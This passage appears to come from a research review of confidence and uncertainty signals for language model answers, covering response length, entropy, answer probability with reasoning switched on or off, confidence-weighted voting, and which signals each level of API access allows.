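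Liu treats length as a sign of difficulty, since a model writes more when a solution goes wrong. Entropy may partly measure difficulty too, because it was moderately correlated with length (r = 0.53). Length was close to useless on TruthfulQA, so it can't replace entropy on factual questions. But on math problems, a detector's score needs to be compared with the score from length alone before anyone concludes that the detector measures uncertainty.

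A signal can also mean different things in different modes of the same model. In the experiment that switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off, Althoubi found that a higher answer probability from the 8-billion-parameter model predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and an incorrect one with reasoning on. A threshold set in one mode would therefore tend to flag correct answers in the other. After a long chain of reasoning, the final answer may mostly repeat a result the model has already written, so its probability would be a poor indicator of whether that result is correct. This would explain why the probability stops predicting correct answers, but not why it predicts incorrect ones.

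Confidence signals were also little help in choosing among sampled answers. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five question sets, or 280 combinations. None beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. When all the samples agree, there is only one answer to vote for, so a confidence signal can only help decide whether to trust it.

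The signals a user can try depend on their access to the model. Probes need the hidden states, so they work only on models the user runs, and they need answers already marked right or wrong. Final-layer entropy needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens, but GPT-5.4's API returned only the most likely one at each step. A user who gets only the probability of each written token can still compute the average probability, which scored within 0.03 of the entropy in Huang and colleagues' test. A user who gets only text can use the response length and the model's own judgment of its answer, but that judgment did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.427 in Liu's test.
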